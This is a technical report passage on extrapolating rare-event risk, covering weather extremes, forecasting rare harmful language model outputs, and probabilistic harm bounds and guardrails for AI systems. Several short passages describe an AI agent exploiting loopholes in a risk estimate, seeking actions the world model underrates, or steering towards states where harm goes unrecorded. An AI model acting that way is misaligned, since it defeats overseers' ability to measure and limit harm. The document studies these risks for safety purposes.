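Adding ensemble members doesn't make up for having few observed events. More members give a more precise estimate of how often the model produces the event, but checking whether the model is right requires real outcomes. Testing forecasts of one event at ten lead times doesn't provide ten times the evidence either, because all ten forecasts are for the same day.

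### Extrapolating to rarer thresholds

Statisticians try to get below these limits by using moderately extreme cases to predict more extreme ones. The usual tool from extreme value theory is the generalized Pareto distribution, fitted to the amount y by which values exceed a high threshold:

$$P(\text{excess} \le y) = 1 - \left(1 + \frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi},$$

where σ sets the scale and ξ the shape. A positive ξ gives a power-law tail, ξ = 0 an exponential tail, and a negative ξ a tail with an upper limit.

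The method assumes that the same distribution continues beyond the data. Analysts check this by raising the threshold. If the model fits, the estimate of ξ should stay roughly constant and the average excess over the threshold should change linearly with it.

Passing these checks still leaves a lot of uncertainty. Sterk and colleagues chose their threshold in this way and fitted the distribution to London wind forecasts at three lead times. All three estimates of ξ were negative, which implies a maximum wind speed. The fitted values put that maximum at about 15 metres per second at a lead time of 21 hours, 11 at 33 hours and 23 at 45 hours (this report's calculation). The forecasts for 21 and 45 hours were both for 3 a.m., so the time of day doesn't explain the difference between 15 and 23. At 45 hours, the estimate of ξ was also within two standard errors of zero, and a ξ of zero would mean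 no upper limit.

Estimating a prediction horizon requires extrapolating the skill of the warnings as well as the size of the events. Ferro's power law for the hit rate makes this possible. For each day, the analyst works out how rare the forecast and the outcome were, and keeps the less extreme of the two rarities. This reduces the problem to a single variable, because the forecast and the outcome both exceed their one-in-a-hundred levels exactly when the less extreme rarity does. The average amount by which the logarithm of this variable exceeds a threshold gives the exponent of the power law. A lower threshold provides more data but makes the approximation worse.

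Extrapolation can work well, as in the Gaussian example with ρ = 0.5. The hit rate is 32% for a one-in-ten event and 13% for a one-in-a-hundred event. A power law through these two points predicts 2.1% for a one-in-10,000 event, close to the true 2.3%. But extrapolation magnifies small errors. Measuring 10% instead of 13% for the one-in-a-hundred event, about one standard error lower with 100 events, would have reduced the prediction to 1.0%.

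### When the rarest events have a different cause

Extrapolation fails more seriously if the most extreme events arise in a different way from the moderate ones. *Dragon-kings* (2012) discusses a catastrophic rainfall in Venezuela in December 1999 that standard extreme-value models could not account for. Süveges and Davison, who had studied the same rainfall, later divided its extremes into three types. Unlike the other large rainfalls, the December event did not come from local convection.

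Strong winds on the coast of China also have mixed causes. *Data-based wind disaster climate identification algorithm and extreme wind speed prediction* (2019) compared typhoons with monsoon winds at three stations. Monsoons and other winds determined the speeds that recur often, while typhoons determined the rarest ones. Typhoons began to determine the speeds at longer return periods for stations further from the sea, so a record long enough for one station could be misleading at another.

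If analysts know the causes, they can model each one as a separate random process and add the rates, as *Generalizations of Langbein's Formula under Non-Stationarity, Mixed Populations, and Over- or Under-Dispersion* (2025) does.

The usual checks may not reveal a missing cause. Suppose ordinary storms exceed a threshold ten times a year, by an exponentially distributed amount that averages one unit. A second kind of storm exceeds it once in 50 years, by an average of four units. A 30-year record has a 55% chance of containing no storm of the second kind. An analyst with such a record would find an exponential tail and conclude that an excess of 11.5 units happens once in 10,000 years. It actually happens about once in 820 years, so the analyst would understate the risk twelvefold. Every threshold check would pass because the ordinary storms do follow the fitted distribution.

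### Very large weather ensembles

AI weather models need so little computing power that forecasters can now run ensembles with thousands of members and rely less on extrapolation. In *Huge Ensembles Part II*, Mahesh, Collins and colleagues (2024) made 15-day forecasts with 7,424 members, starting on each of the 92 days of summer 2023. They combined 29 separately trained networks with 256 slightly different starting states for each. They chose this size because it takes about 7,000 draws from a normal distribution to produce a value four standard deviations from the mean, and about a million to produce one five standard deviations away.

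A larger ensemble reduces sampling error. In a ten-day forecast for Shreveport, Louisiana, 1,340 of 7,424 members exceeded the threshold for extreme heat, or 18%, with a 95% interval of 17.1–18.9%. A 58-member ensemble gave 17%, with an interval of 8.6–28%. These intervals account only for sampling error, so a narrow interval does not mean the model is accurate.

Increasing the ensemble from 58 to 7,424 members improved the average CRPS and threshold-weighted CRPS by less than about 5%. A small gain is expected because the size penalty for an ideal 58-member ensemble is only about one part in 58. The large ensemble was about 20% better on the outcome-weighted CRPS, which worsens more when few members exceed the threshold.

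Mahesh and colleagues also counted how often unusually warm temperatures exceeded every ensemble member's forecast. This happened with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble in about 3.5% of cases, and in those cases the large ensemble nearly always included a member that was hot enough. But more members give a wider range even if the model is no better, and nobody knows in advance which member will be right.

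Mahesh and colleagues also used samples of different sizes from the large ensemble to estimate the average land temperature that one member in a thousand exceeds. Taking the percentile directly needed about 7,000 members to avoid bias, while extrapolating with extreme value theory needed about 3,000. With fewer members, both methods underestimated the temperature. Extrapolation therefore roughly halved the number of members required, but 50 would still be far too few. Even 7,424 members would have a 48% chance of containing no example of a 1-in-10,000 event.

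Older forecasts can also be pooled into a very large sample. *Wind and Wave Extremes over the World Oceans from Very Large Ensembles* (2014) used enough ten-day forecasts to estimate 100-year winds and waves directly, without fitting an extreme-value distribution. But global models of the time underestimated tropical cyclones, so the estimates were much too low where those storms occur, and adding more forecasts from the same models would not have corrected this.

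### Rare behaviour of language models

Language model developers have a similar problem, because they test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries, but users may then send it billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) used extreme value theory to predict the worst query in a large deployment from a small test.

A test query may produce no harmful answer and still have a small chance of producing one. Jones and colleagues call this chance the query's elicitation probability, P. They convert it to a score,

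$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln P),$$

and assume that, among the riskiest queries, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls in a straight line. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to rarer queries.

Suppose, for example, that one query in 100 scores above −2 and one in 1,000 scores above −1. These scores correspond to elicitation probabilities of 0.06% and 7%. Extending the line predicts that one query in 100,000 will score above 1, which corresponds to a probability of 69%. The results of a 1,000-query test could therefore look fairly safe and still imply that a larger deployment will include a query that usually succeeds.

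Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest probability that any single query in a set of 10,000 to 90,000 would elicit such information. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

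Forecasts based on average behaviour were less accurate than those based on the tail. A simpler method, which fitted a normal distribution to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the tail method. When predicting how often queries would exceed a fixed elicitation probability, the simpler method was wrong by three to four orders of magnitude and the tail method by about 0.8.

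These forecasts extrapolate risk over the number of queries, not over lead time. All the queries came from the same distribution, so the study doesn't show how long a forecast stays valid as users change their behaviour. Jones and colleagues suggest using the method during deployment to predict how much longer a model can run at low risk. Converting a number of queries into a length of time in this way would work only if future queries resemble past ones.

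Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, examined when the extrapolation fails. The forecast is too low if the tail is heavier than the straight line implies, and too high if it is lighter. Even when the tail does follow a straight line, the usual way of fitting that line to ten scores makes the forecast too high on average. The forecast can be far too low if the test lacks a rare kind of query that occurs in deployment, as with the unseen storms.

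Schwarzer and Niekum also found underestimates in practice. On real user prompts marked as toxic, they forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In another experiment, they set the riskiest prompts at 0.32% of the total, so a test of 44 prompts had an 87% chance of containing none of them (this report's calculation).

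They retrained the language model until the forecast became accurate. This reduced the squared error by factors of 14 to 60 in their two main experiments, one of which used a navigation task instead of a language model. Weather forecasters can't similarly change the weather to make its extremes easier to extrapolate. The method still requires a large set of training cases that includes the rare kinds of failure, so it doesn't help with kinds that nobody has thought of.

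Developers can also make rare harmful outputs more common during testing and correct for it afterwards. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sampled answers from a less safe version of a model, then weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to produce it, relative to the less safe version. This technique, called importance sampling, could estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. At that rate, 500 ordinary samples would have only a 5% chance of including any harmful answers.

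Importance sampling avoids the limit set by ensemble size. Here it also samples the system that people will use, whereas a weather model only imitates the atmosphere. But each estimate applies to one exact query. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a query, without any attempt to trick the model, could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. A developer therefore still has to sample the queries that users will send, and the test may miss the rarest ones.

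## What a bound on harm over a period claims

A harm bound is an upper limit on the probability of a specified harm over a whole period, so it must account for every step in that period and any errors in the model behind it. An estimate of the risk from one query, or on one day, is not yet a harm bound.

### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines a guaranteed-safe AI system by three components. The world model describes how the AI system's outputs affect the world. The safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier uses the world model to check the AI system against the specification, and produces evidence that outsiders can audit.

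The strongest guarantee a verifier can give is a proof that the system always meets the specification. Another is a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation, where "sound" means that the probability is never higher than the bound. If neither is possible, an estimate of the bound that converges with more computing also meets the definition. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, with no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, with a proof short enough for people to check. Sound probability bounds are at level 9. All these guarantees hold relative to the world model, so even a sound verifier can still be wrong about the real world if the model is inaccurate.

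The definition sets no time limit. Under it, the world model should cover "all potential future effects" of the system and its environment that matter to the specification, and should overapproximate them conservatively "if feasible". Overapproximating means allowing for more possibilities than can occur, so that the model leaves out no real danger. For example, a model can list a range of things a person might do instead of predicting exactly what they will do, and the verifier then has to check the specification for each one.

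Any time limit therefore comes from the specification or from how people deploy the system. Dalrymple and colleagues describe running a system for a finite period, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless it passes verification again. They argue that a shorter period makes verification easier. They also doubt testing alone can support guarantees over long periods, because inputs drift and powerful AI itself creates new situations. They suggest monitoring the system for signs that the world model is inaccurate, with a backup for systems that can't just stop, such as the controller of a moving car.

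Dalrymple and colleagues give two replies to the possible objection that the world is too chaotic to model well enough. They argue that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that an AI system able to carry out complicated plans reliably must live in a world predictable enough to model. The second reply works for harm that an AI system plans but less well for accidents, because an AI system could cause a power blackout that neither it nor anyone else can predict.

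### Harm within k steps

To state a harm bound formally, divide the period T into k steps. Bacci and Parker (2020), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define the probability of reaching a failure state within k steps by working backwards from the end. Write h_k(s) for this probability when the system starts in state s, and P(s, s′) for the probability of moving from s to s′ in one step. Then

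$$h_k(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \text{ is harmful} \\ 0 & \text{if } s \text{ is not harmful and } k = 0 \\ \sum_{s'} P(s,s')\, h_{k-1}(s') & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The harm bound is the claim that h_k ≤ ε for the starting state.

Suppose a power grid is either normal, strained or blacked out. At each step, a normal grid has a 1% chance of becoming strained and otherwise stays normal. A strained grid has a 10% chance of blacking out, a 50% chance of returning to normal and a 40% chance of staying strained. The next table applies the formula one step at a time. All figures for this grid and the other worked examples below are the author's own calculations.

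| Steps k | Blackout within k steps, starting from normal | Starting from strained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.10% | 14% |
| 3 | 0.24% | 15.7% |
| 4 | 0.39% | 16.4% |
| 5 | 0.55% | 16.7% |

For instance, the 0.24% is 0.99 × 0.10% + 0.01 × 14%. Someone who looked only one step ahead from the normal state would find no risk.

Real systems have too many states for such a table. Bacci and Parker group states into boxes and assume the worst case within each box. They prove that the result is never lower than the exact probability, but the grouping makes the bound looser. If one box contained both the normal and the strained grid, the worst case would be a 10% risk at every step, and the five-step bound would be 41%. That bound would be correct but of little use to an operator whose grid starts out normal.

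Their bounds cover neural-network controllers for two standard control problems, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging a pendulum. They assume the model of the physical environment is known exactly, and the only randomness comes from faults in carrying out the controller's actions. Most environments outside a laboratory don't meet these assumptions.

### How small risks accumulate

A risk of one in a million per step sounds negligible. Over 10,000 steps, it gives a probability of harm of

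$$1 - (1 - 0.000001)^{10{,}000} \approx 1\%.$$

This calculation assumes that the risk is one in a million at each step whatever has happened before, provided no harm has occurred yet. Without that assumption, one can still add the probabilities. If p_t is the probability of harm at step t, then

$$\Pr(\text{harm within } k \text{ steps}) \le p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_k.$$

This holds however the steps depend on each other, because the sum counts every period with harm at least once, and counts a period with several harmful steps several times. Dependence can make the true probability lower than the sum, but never higher. In the earlier example of ten days with a 1% risk each, the probability reached the 10% limit only when the event never happened twice.

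Limiting the probability of harm to 1 in 1,000 per year allows an average risk of about 2.7 in a million per day. Adding up the risks of each step gives a good approximation of the probability of harm while the total is small, but the sum is useless once it passes 100%. With a constant risk of 10% per step, the sum over 25 steps is 250%, while the probability of harm is 93%.

Adding failure rates works for a system that fails if any step fails. A system that fails only when all its safeguards fail needs more care, because the combined rate depends on whether the safeguards fail independently. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that two redundant components, each with a failure rate of at most 1/n, have a combined failure rate of at most 1/n² if they fail independently. With n = 1,000, that is one in a million. But if both components fail on the same inputs, the combined rate could be as high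 as 1 in 1,000.

*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for software agents that must obey security policies. The checks a policy relies on can fail at random, as when a detector misses personal information. The paper's method computes an upper limit on the probability of a policy violation, and this limit holds for every possible correlation between the checks.

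### How model error uses up the budget

The calculations so far assume that the world model's probabilities are correct. We can allow for errors by comparing the model's distribution for the next state with the true one. Their total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. If it is 0.01, the model's probability for any event is wrong by at most one percentage point.

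Suppose this distance is at most δ at every step, from every state. Let g_j be the true probability of harm within j steps and P* the true transition probabilities. From any state that is not yet harmful,

$$g_j(s) - h_j(s) = \sum_{s'} P^*(s,s')\left[g_{j-1}(s') - h_{j-1}(s')\right] + \sum_{s'} \left[P^*(s,s') - P(s,s')\right] h_{j-1}(s').$$

The first sum is the average gap between truth and model with one step fewer to go. The second is at most δ, because h lies between 0 and 1. The gap starts at zero and grows by at most δ per step, so after k steps

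$$g_k \le h_k + k\delta.$$

If the model's harm probability is at most p per step, the bound holds for k steps as long as k(p + δ) ≤ ε. With ε = 0.001, p of 2 in a million and δ of 8 in a million, it holds for 100 steps. Reducing p to zero by making the AI system safer would extend this only to 125 steps, while a perfect model (δ = 0) would extend it to 500.

| Model error per step, δ | Steps the bound lasts |
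|---|---|
| 0 | 500 |
| 8 in a million | 100 |
| 100 in a million | 9 |
| 1,000 in a million | 0 |

Dalrymple and colleagues give a similar rule in a footnote. If a policy provably meets its specification over n steps in the model, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, then the policy meets the specification in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. Their ε is a model error, like δ here, and the two rules nearly agree when the errors are small.

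The allowance kδ can't be much smaller in general. If the modelled risk is zero and the true risk is δ at every step, the gap after k steps is 1 − (1 − δ)^k, which is almost kδ when kδ is small. *On the effect of perturbation of conditional probabilities in total variation* (2013) also contains a two-state example in which the accumulated difference equals the paper's upper bound. That paper measures distance on a scale twice as large as the one used here.

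But for many errors, kδ is far too pessimistic. Suppose the true chance of the grid becoming strained is 1.1%, not the model's 1%, so δ is 0.1 percentage points. The model's five-step risk is 0.55%, so the kδ bound is 1.05%, but the true risk is only 0.61% because most periods of strain end without a blackout. If the model's error is instead to leave out a 0.1% chance per step that the normal grid blacks out directly, δ is the same but the true five-step risk is 1.04%, close to the bound.

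*Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulation for Continuous-Time Markov Chains* (2025) reports similarly pessimistic bounds for continuous-time models. Its general bounds on the error approach 1 exponentially fast as the period grows, although the actual error is usually much smaller. The bounds assume the largest possible error throughout and don't account for the fact that cases that have already reached the target state can't add further error.

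### Why average accuracy does not make δ small near harm

The derivation needs only the expected error at each step, so an average would be enough if it covered the situations the deployed system meets. But the average has to be extremely small. A model could predict perfectly on 9,999 steps out of 10,000 and still use up the whole allowance of 8 in a million by missing an 8% risk of harm on the remaining step. This error adds only 0.00000064 to its average Brier score. A test of a few thousand steps would probably not include the dangerous situation.

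Total variation also includes errors that have nothing to do with harm. If the mean of a model's normal distribution is wrong by one hundredth of a standard deviation, the distance is 0.4%, about 500 times the allowed 8 in a million, but the probability of a one-in-a-million extreme changes by only about 5%. No realistic weather or economic model could satisfy that limit on δ for every event. A practical bound therefore has to directly limit the error in predicted harm, which is the second sum in the derivation. The bound then depends on the model's probabilities in the few states that lead to harm, where data are scarcest.

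An AI system can also make those states less rare. If it looks for useful actions that the world model rates as safe, it will tend to find actions whose danger the model underestimates. The model's accuracy on past data is then weak evidence of its accuracy on the chosen actions.

### A bound when the true theory is unknown

One can bound harm by keeping many candidate models and using the predictions of the more pessimistic ones, instead of assuming a limit on one model's error. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) develop such a bound in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* They compare the candidate models to a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory of the world. The highest risk that any member predicts is then a safe upper limit on the true risk. An absurd theory could predict high risk for every action, so they also take into account how well each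 theory explains the data.

Each theory starts with a prior probability, which Bayes' rule updates to a posterior probability as observations arrive. The bound requires the set of theories to be finite or countable and to include the true theory, with a prior above zero.

In the simpler case, the observations are independent draws from one distribution and no two theories are identical, so the posterior probability of the true theory approaches 1 as observations accumulate. The verifier picks the theory with the largest product of posterior probability and predicted probability of harm. After enough observations, the probability of harm under that theory is at least as high as the true probability. The theorem does not give the number of observations needed.

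Observations from an acting AI system are rarely independent, because its actions affect what it sees next. The posterior probability of the true theory may then never approach 1, but it is unlikely to fall far below the prior. Bengio and colleagues show that the inverse of this posterior does not rise on average. By a standard inequality, the chance that the posterior ever drops below η times the prior is therefore at most η.

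The bound therefore uses only the set of theories whose posterior probability is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that theory and every theory ranked above it. If α is less than η times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − η the true theory stays in this set at every step, and the highest probability of harm under any theory in the set is a valid upper bound on the true probability.

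An example with four theories, each with a prior of 25%, shows the trade-off.

| Theory | Posterior | Posterior as a share of the total so far | Predicted harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 100% | 0.1% |
| B | 30% | 33% | 0.2% |
| C | 8% | 8.2% | 3% |
| D | 2% | 2% | 50% |

With α = 0.05, the verifier drops theory D and the bound is 3%, but the guarantee holds with a probability of slightly under 80%. To raise that probability to 99%, α must be below 0.0025. Theory D then stays in the set and the bound rises to 50%, although the average prediction, weighted by the posteriors, is only 1.4%. With millions of theories, the true one could have a tiny prior, so the verifier would have to keep some very unlikely theories to give a strong guarantee.

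### What the Bayesian bound leaves open about long periods

The probability η covers the whole sequence of observations, so the verifier does not pay for it again at each step. The harm probability itself covers only one step in one context. If a guardrail blocks every action whose bound exceeds C, the probability of harm within k steps is at most

$$\eta + kC$$

With a budget of ε = 0.001 over 100 steps, one could set η to 0.0005 and C to 5 in a million (the author's own derivation). Even 99% confidence would make η 0.01, ten times the budget.

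The mathematics would also allow "harm" to mean harm at any time in the next k steps, which removes the need to add up single steps. But the verifier would then have to calculate each theory's risk over the whole period, taking into account how the AI system would behave later.

Bengio and colleagues tested their 2024 bounds in a game of up to 25 steps with ten possible actions, in which a reward above a threshold caused an explosion. Even a guardrail that used the true theory led to frequent explosions when it allowed a 10% risk per step. With a small α, the guardrail based on the bound for dependent data blocked nearly every action, so the agent earned little reward.

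With a large α, the bound was at least as high as the true risk more often than the theorem guarantees. But for actions with a true risk of 50%, the bound was usually too low. The good overall record came from less dangerous actions, so a developer who checked only how often the bound held overall would have missed its failure on the most dangerous ones.

The experiment was small enough to compute the posteriors. In realistic problems, a neural network would have to estimate them. Bengio and colleagues leave open how to correct for the network's errors and how to stop an agent from learning to exploit loopholes in the risk estimate.

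### Single answers and whole deployments in newer work

Some of the same researchers later wrote about a "Scientist AI", which would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes basing the AI's predictions on a Bayesian posterior that favours simple theories consistent with the data. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) treats the risk of one answer separately from the risk of a whole deployment.

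Their guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a set threshold, compared with giving no answer. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of harm. They have to assume that the total increase over the deployment stays within a second threshold, because they state that meeting the first does not guarantee this. For example, 1,000 answers that each raised the log-odds by 0.01 would together raise them by 10, which would turn a one-in-a-million risk into a risk of about 2%.

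Their main theorem puts an upper bound on the probability that training produces a predictor whose deployment exceeds the second threshold. The bound is the product of two quantities. The first is the largest share of predictors that are dangerous at any level of training loss, before training begins. The second is a factor for how much training could increase that share. They argue that both should be small, because serious harm would require many coordinated errors and training never rewards a predictor for its effects on the world. They do not measure either quantity for a real system.

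The theorem also leaves out honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing. It measures harm using the Bayesian posterior, so it would not count a danger that the posterior misses. Bengio and colleagues write in the 2026 paper that their accuracy guarantee applies to the distribution of queries as a whole, and that a predictor may still be overconfident on rare ones. Those may include the queries that matter most for preventing harm.

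Research on the wider framework has shifted towards tools. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme on the framework called Safeguarded AI. ARIA (2025) announced that the programme would stop investing in specialised AI systems to use its verification tools, because general AI models were improving faster than expected, and would broaden the tools instead. Ammann's May 2026 plan for the programme, *Safeguarded AI*, makes cybersecurity the first focus for applications.

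One of Ammann's example specifications is an upper bound on the probability of harm "relative to a do-nothing counterfactual". This bound limits only the risk that the AI adds. If a region has a 1-in-1,000 chance of a blackout each year without any AI, a limit of 1 in 1,000 on the total yearly risk rules out any AI controller that adds risk. A relative bound avoids this problem, but it requires the world model to also predict what would have happened without the controller.

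World models good enough for either kind of bound are still hard to build. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) acknowledges this and lists them as a research priority. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn models suited to formal analysis, and cites earlier work in which researchers could measure the error from simplifying the environment. Such a measurement could supply a value for δ if it covers the rare states that lead to harm.

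## Choosing the horizon for a harm bound

A harm bound that covers too short a period may expire before anyone can shut the AI system down safely, but if it extends too far ahead, the world model's probabilities for the later days may be wrong. The horizon can be set using measured forecast skill, either on average or on extremes. It can also be set using calibration, which is closer to the claim made in a harm bound.

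### Three candidate horizons

The mean-skill horizon is the easiest to estimate, because every day provides data. It works best when a single correlation governs both ordinary and extreme conditions, as in the Gaussian example. An analyst can measure that correlation on ordinary days and use it to calculate the risk of any extreme. The mean-skill horizon fails when harm has a cause that doesn't show up in data from ordinary days, such as a kind of storm that strikes once in 50 years, because a model that leaves out such storms scores almost as well on average.

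The tail-skill horizon is measured on the extreme events that a harm bound concerns, but there are few of them to measure it with. It helps people choose between models and decide whether warnings are worth issuing. However, a model can have a good tail score and still understate the risk. On the deepest heat records, two of the AI ensembles that Van Velthoven and colleagues tested scored better than ECMWF's ensemble, but their probabilities added up to only about two thirds of the number of records that occurred. If someone had used those probabilities as upper limits, the number of records would have exceeded the limit by about half.

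The calibration horizon tests the limit itself. Suppose an operator certifies a period, meaning that she lets the AI system run, whenever the model puts the probability of harm at ε or less. The calibration horizon is the longest lead time up to which

$$\Pr(\text{harm} \mid \text{certified}) \le \varepsilon,$$

so that harm follows certified periods no more often than the stated limit. The best case for this horizon is a system with a long record under the conditions it will face, because the operator can simply count.

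An ideal forecast has an unlimited calibration horizon because it is calibrated at every lead time, but so does a model so cautious that it never certifies any period. The calibration horizon is therefore of little use without the share of periods that the operator can certify. Testing it also takes a lot of data. For ε = 0.2%, supporting the limit with 95% confidence takes about 1,500 independent certified periods without harm.

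The forecast skill needed for a harm bound depends on whether the base rate is already below ε and whether the AI system changes the conditions.

### When the base rate is already below the limit

If harm occurs less often than the limit allows and conditions are stable, the operator needs no forecast. Suppose the limit is 2% for any one day and the event happens on 1% of days. The bound then holds for a day next week or next year, even beyond the range where forecasts have any skill. It also holds for longer periods, as long as the accumulated risk stays below the limit.

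A base-rate bound describes days in general, but an operator with a forecast may know that a particular day is worse. In the Gaussian example, the ideal forecast made 3.5 days ahead puts the risk above 2% on 14% of days. At 11.5 days ahead, it does so on only 0.2% of days, because the signal differs little between days. The bound is weaker if the operator ignores a known danger, but not if the forecast merely loses skill.

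The base rate itself comes from limited evidence. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an autonomous vehicle that drives a million miles without needing its test driver to intervene, and conclude that its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. We can be only about 63% confident in that conclusion, and a 95% upper limit would be about three per million miles (this report's own arithmetic). Dalrymple and colleagues add that the estimate could become invalid if human drivers got used to autonomous vehicles and drove more aggressively around them.

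Base rates can also become outdated because the risk has fallen. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. A bound based on the older bridges would have been valid for the newer ones, but more than 60 times higher than their actual failure rate.

### When the base rate is above the limit

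Suppose the limit is 0.2% and the event still happens on 1% of days. The base rate is above the limit, so the operator can't rely on it, and the model has to identify days with less than a fifth of the usual risk. Bengio and colleagues' guardrail makes the same kind of decision about each action.

In the Gaussian example, the ideal probability is at most ε when the signal satisfies

$$X \le \frac{2.326 + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\;\Phi^{-1}(\varepsilon)}{\rho},$$

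where Φ⁻¹(ε) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability ε. For ε = 0.2% it is −2.88. The next table shows how often the signal is low enough, with ρ = e^(−τ/5) as before. Each certified period is a single day, and all figures for the Gaussian example in this section are the author's own calculations.

| Lead time (days) | Correlation ρ | Brier skill, 1% event | Days certified, ε = 0.2% | Days certified, ε = 2% |
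|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.38 | 88% | 94% |
| 1.8 | 0.7 | 0.12 | 65% | 89% |
| 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.034 | 37% | 86% |
| 6.0 | 0.3 | 0.008 | 8% | 89% |
| 11.5 | 0.1 | 0.0007 | Almost none | 99.8% |

As skill disappears, every forecast approaches the base rate of 1%, so eventually nearly every day qualifies under the 2% limit and no day qualifies under the 0.2% limit. A favourable signal of −2, which only 2.3% of days fall below, lowers the forecast risk to 0.006% at 3.5 days ahead, but only to 0.6% at 11.5 days.

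With the stricter limit, more than a third of days qualify as safe at 3.5 days ahead, although the Brier skill is only about 3%. A day qualifies if the signal lowers its risk from 1% to 0.2%, and a signal slightly below average is enough to do that. Predicting an event would require a signal strong enough to raise the risk from 1% to something like 50%, and signals that strong almost never occur at this lead time.

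The certified days make up 37% of all days and contain only 3% of the events, but they contribute only about 0.003 of the total skill of 0.034 because the Brier score barely distinguishes one small probability from another.

Neither of the usual skill horizons is the lead time at which certification stops working. At a cut-off of 0.05, the tail-skill horizon is 2.9 days, when 46% of days still qualify for certification. An operator who stopped there would miss many days that she could have certified further ahead. The mean-skill horizon, based on variance explained, is 7.5 days, when only 1.6% of days qualify. If she ran the system on every day up to that horizon, the average risk would be five times the limit.

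The 37% comes from applying the limit to each day separately. On average, the event happens on only 0.08% of the certified days. If only this average had to stay within 0.2%, the operator could certify 63% of days, but the riskiest of them would have a risk of 0.6%. This looser rule satisfies the definition of the calibration horizon, but it is unsafe if activity concentrates on the riskiest certified days, as it might when an AI system chooses its own actions.

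Testing the limit also takes longer as fewer days qualify. If days were independent, collecting 1,500 certified days would take about 11 years at 3.5 days ahead and 50 years at 6 days ahead. Even the ideal forecaster would have only a 31% chance of completing the test at 3.5 days ahead without an event.

### Overstated and understated risk

Overstating the risk has different consequences from understating it. In the next table, the forecaster predicts 3.5 days ahead under a limit of 0.2%, and she misstates every true probability by multiplying or dividing it by a constant.

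| Stated risk compared with true risk | Days certified | Frequency of harm on certified days | Highest true risk on a certified day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times | 7% | 0.01% | 0.02% |
| Twice | 24% | 0.04% | 0.1% |
| Equal | 37% | 0.08% | 0.2% |
| Half | 52% | 0.14% | 0.4% |
| One tenth | 86% | 0.46% | 2% |
| One thousandth | 100% | 1% | Nearly 100% |

If the operator overstates the risk tenfold, the bound still holds, but she loses permission to run on four fifths of the days she could have certified. An estimate ten times too low lets her run on more than twice as many days as a correct one would, but harm then follows more than twice as often as the limit allows.

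An operator notices lost permission immediately because the system stands idle, but if risk is understated tenfold, she would wait about eight months on average for the first harm. Simply counting harms might never expose a forecaster who halves every probability, because the overall frequency stays within the limit even though the risk on some days is twice what it should be.

People who want a reliable bound therefore have good reason to prefer models that overstate risk. But overstating risk can keep an AI system idle when it would have prevented accidents, and a bound that counts only the harm from running the system leaves those accidents out.

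### When the AI system changes the conditions

Past frequencies describe conditions without the AI system, or with an earlier version of it. If the system's actions affect the risk, the operator can't use those frequencies unadjusted, and the model has to predict the effects of those actions.

Suppose the AI system runs a network closer to its physical limit, which raises the outcome in the Gaussian example by half a standard deviation after the forecast is made. The base rate of harm rises from 1% to 3.4%. If the model doesn't account for this effect, it still certifies 37% of days at 3.5 days ahead, but harm follows on 0.47% of them. A calibration record collected before deployment would have shown 0.08%, so the bound would be false even though the record looked excellent.

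If the operator knows only that the effect is an increase of between zero and half a standard deviation, she can allow for it by assuming the worst case every day. The bound is then valid again, but only 9% of days qualify.

Ordinary days can help detect a change like this. The increase would cause a persistent error in the average forecast, which the operator could detect at three standard errors with about 27 independent forecasts. The operator would otherwise wait more than 200 certified days, on average, for the first harm. Measuring mean skill has the advantage of abundant data, even when the mean-skill horizon is the wrong one for the bound. But this check would miss a change that affects only the tail, such as a new kind of failure.

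A record of few harms can also mislead if the AI system influences the record. Bengio and colleagues point out that an agent might steer towards states where harm has occurred but isn't recorded in the data. The operator then needs a way to observe harm that the system can't affect.

### Renewing a short bound

Issuing a bound for a short period and then renewing it avoids the need for distant forecasts. At half a day ahead, 88% of days in the Gaussian example meet the 0.2% limit, compared with 37% at 3.5 days. With new observations, the operator may also be able to stop before a danger she could not have foreseen earlier.

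Risk keeps accumulating when a daily bound is renewed. If the risk were exactly 0.2% each day, regardless of what had happened before, the chance of harm at least once in a year would be 52%. A limit for the whole year has to cover every renewal.

The operator must also have time to act when she refuses to renew. If a safe shutdown takes two days, she has to certify each day at least two days ahead, and 61% of days qualify at that lead time.

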